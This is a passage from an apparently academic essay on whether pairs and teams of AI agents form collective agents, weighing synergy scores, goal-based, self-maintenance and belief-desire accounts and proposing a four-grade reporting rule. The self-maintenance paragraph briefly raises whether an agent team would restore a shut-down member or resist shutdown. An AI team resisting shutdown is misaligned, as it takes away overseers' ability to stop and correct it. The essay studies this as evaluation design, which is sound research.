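The parity pair's results are evidence that the two agents share a pattern that neither has alone, but not that the pattern serves a purpose. High dependence without synergy, as in the copying pair, suggests that the agents follow a leader, draw on a common source or share a default. The zeros in the last column show that unconnected individuals produced both the independent pair's positive Ψ and the mice's good score for a group goal.

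The conferring pair is the only one we described as having a group goal. Both measures that look ahead to the next round miss its coordination, which happens within each round. The measure in the last column detects it but gives the parity pair exactly the same value, so we have to look beyond the scores to separate the two pairs. The conferring agents' goal concerns something outside their own messages, whether someone inspects the site, and we can use it to predict what the second agent will do if the experimenter closes the first agent's road.

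### Four accounts of group agency

Whether the conferring pair is an agent depends on what agency requires. Some researchers treat emergence itself as a sign of a unified group. For example, Riedl describes the groups with the theory-of-mind prompt as a "dynamically stable, integrated, goal-directed unit". The best argument for this approach is that an observer can attribute goals to almost anything, whereas a synergy score doesn't depend on guessing the group's goals. The score might therefore reveal a collective that nobody had thought to look for.

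This is a sensible way to find candidates. But the magnet shows that integration isn't sufficient for agency, and the copies in lockstep suggest that it isn't necessary. The philosopher Christian List also separates integration from agency. In *What is it Like to be a Group Agent?* (2016), he accepts that companies and states can be agents but tentatively argues that they lack consciousness, drawing on a theory that ties consciousness to integrated information. Defenders of emergence scores could strengthen their case by showing that high-scoring teams adapt better when the route to their goal changes.

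Jørgensen and colleagues give a goal-based account, in which a group is an agent if treating it as one predicts its behaviour. This account has the advantage of applying to any group, whatever it is made of and however it is organized, even if its members want different things. List argues in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* that such agency is real and not a figure of speech. If we can't explain what some organized groups do without treating them as agents, and if being indispensable to an explanation is provisional evidence that a property is real, we have provisional grounds for believing that those groups are agents. List points out that a profit-maximizing firm may fit the economists' model of a self-interested rational agent better than any human does.

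The magnet is a problem here too, because it scores above chance for a group goal. The probability of an arrangement of its spins is proportional to exp(β × number of matching neighbours), which is exactly the maximum entropy policy of a single agent whose goal is for neighbouring spins to match. But that goal concerns only the magnet's own state, and a model that gives each spin the goal of matching its own neighbours predicts the magnet equally well. An analyst can exclude the magnet by requiring that the group goal concern an outcome outside the group and predict behaviour better than separate goals do.

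A deeper objection is that neither kind of score shows where a goal comes from. *Defining Agency*, by Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, requires an agent to define its own boundary, to be an active source of its interaction with its surroundings, and to regulate that interaction by its own norms. A pen, a lamp and a computer make up a workplace only for the person who uses them, and the agents listed in a configuration file may likewise be a team only for the person who uses them. An agent can meet the second condition without supplying the energy, since a gliding bird acts even though the wind carries it. The three don't think statistical measures of influence can settle whether a system meets this condition, partly because these measures make assumptions that often fail in complex systems.

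Stapleton and Froese (2015), in *Is Collective Agency a Coherent Idea?*, apply these conditions to groups. In their view, multi-agent software does not qualify as an agent because its designers set its boundaries and goals. A flock may meet the first two conditions, but it has no needs to regulate, because it exists whenever its members follow the flocking rules and stops existing when they don't. Insect colonies come closest to meeting all the conditions. They recognize members by chemical markers, guard their entrances and keep food and temperature within a range that the colony can survive. Stapleton and Froese add that agency comes in degrees and may be visible only on some timescales.

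In *A Matter of Time*, López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026) distinguish autonomy, goal-directedness and agency, which discussions of agency often merge. A system is autonomous if it regenerates the constraints that keep it going, and goal-directed if its activity favours its survival. To be an agent, it must also anticipate possible futures and adjust how it interacts with its surroundings accordingly. They warn that if any preferred state counts as a goal, we can no longer distinguish a system's own norms from functions a user has imposed.

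An experimenter could test for self-maintenance by shutting down one agent, without asking for a replacement, and seeing whether the others restore the missing role. A developer's restart script would also restore it, so the experimenter has to check whether the team's own activity restored the role. By this standard, the team that proved Fermat's Last Theorem was probably not an agent, since people formed it and gave it its goal. The standard seems too strict for predicting harm, because a harmful goal is dangerous wherever it came from. But self-maintenance is relevant to whether a team would resist a shutdown.

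The fourth account, which List developed with Philip Pettit, requires a group to represent the world and to have motives. List treats these representations and motives as beliefs and desires that give reasons for action. For example, someone who wants tea and believes there is some in the kitchen has a reason to go there. Members of a group agent may disagree deeply. Cooperation alone doesn't make a group an agent, and when workers go on strike together, List still locates the agency in the individuals.

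List and the goal-based account are most likely to disagree here about the conferring pair. A many-agent model that includes the pair's messages predicts their choices just as well as a single-agent model does, so treating the pair as one agent is useful shorthand but not indispensable. List would therefore probably call their behavior joint action.

A team with a shared database allows a more direct test of beliefs and desires. An experimenter could add a false record that a software library is insecure, then give one copy of the team the goal of security and another the goal of speed. If the record works like a belief, the first copy should replace the library, and the second should have much less reason to. Agents that only react to the word "insecure" would replace it in both cases.

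### A graded rule for reporting

Since these accounts set different standards, "the group is an agent" is too vague to report by itself. Four grades of claim would be clearer:

1. *Dependence.* The members' behaviour is related. This requires a score that differs from a null model that preserves each member's own habits, and that holds up under a second estimator or definition.
2. *Coordination.* The members respond to one another, and not only to a shared prompt, input or feedback signal. The experimenter must change one member's private context and find that others change their behaviour by more than they do between ordinary reruns. Synergy can help to describe the coordination, but isn't required.
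3. *Goal pursuit by the whole.* The group goal concerns an outcome beyond the group's own messages. It must predict new runs better than a model in which the members read one another's messages but pursue their own assignments. It must also predict how they adapt after the experimenter announces a change in how the outcome can be reached.
4. *Collective agent.* One goal continues to predict the group's behaviour across many kinds of intervention, including the replacement of any one member. The group acts on its shared record in ways that depend on its goal, and its choices are more consistent than random choices or a single member's defaults can explain. The report should say which account of agency it relies on, and claim self-maintenance only if a separate test supports it.

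Judged by their logs alone, the parity, copying and conferring pairs reach the first grade. The independent pair and the mice reach no grade. The conferring pair would reach the third grade if it passed the tests with private contexts and new runs, and if the second agent took over when the first agent's road closed. It would still not reach the fourth, because nobody has replaced one of its members or tested the pair in other situations.

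A weak result at the first grade shouldn't end the investigation, because members who have divided their work well may not reveal that they would cover for one another until an intervention disrupts that work. An analyst with only a log should therefore report the higher grades as untested rather than failed.
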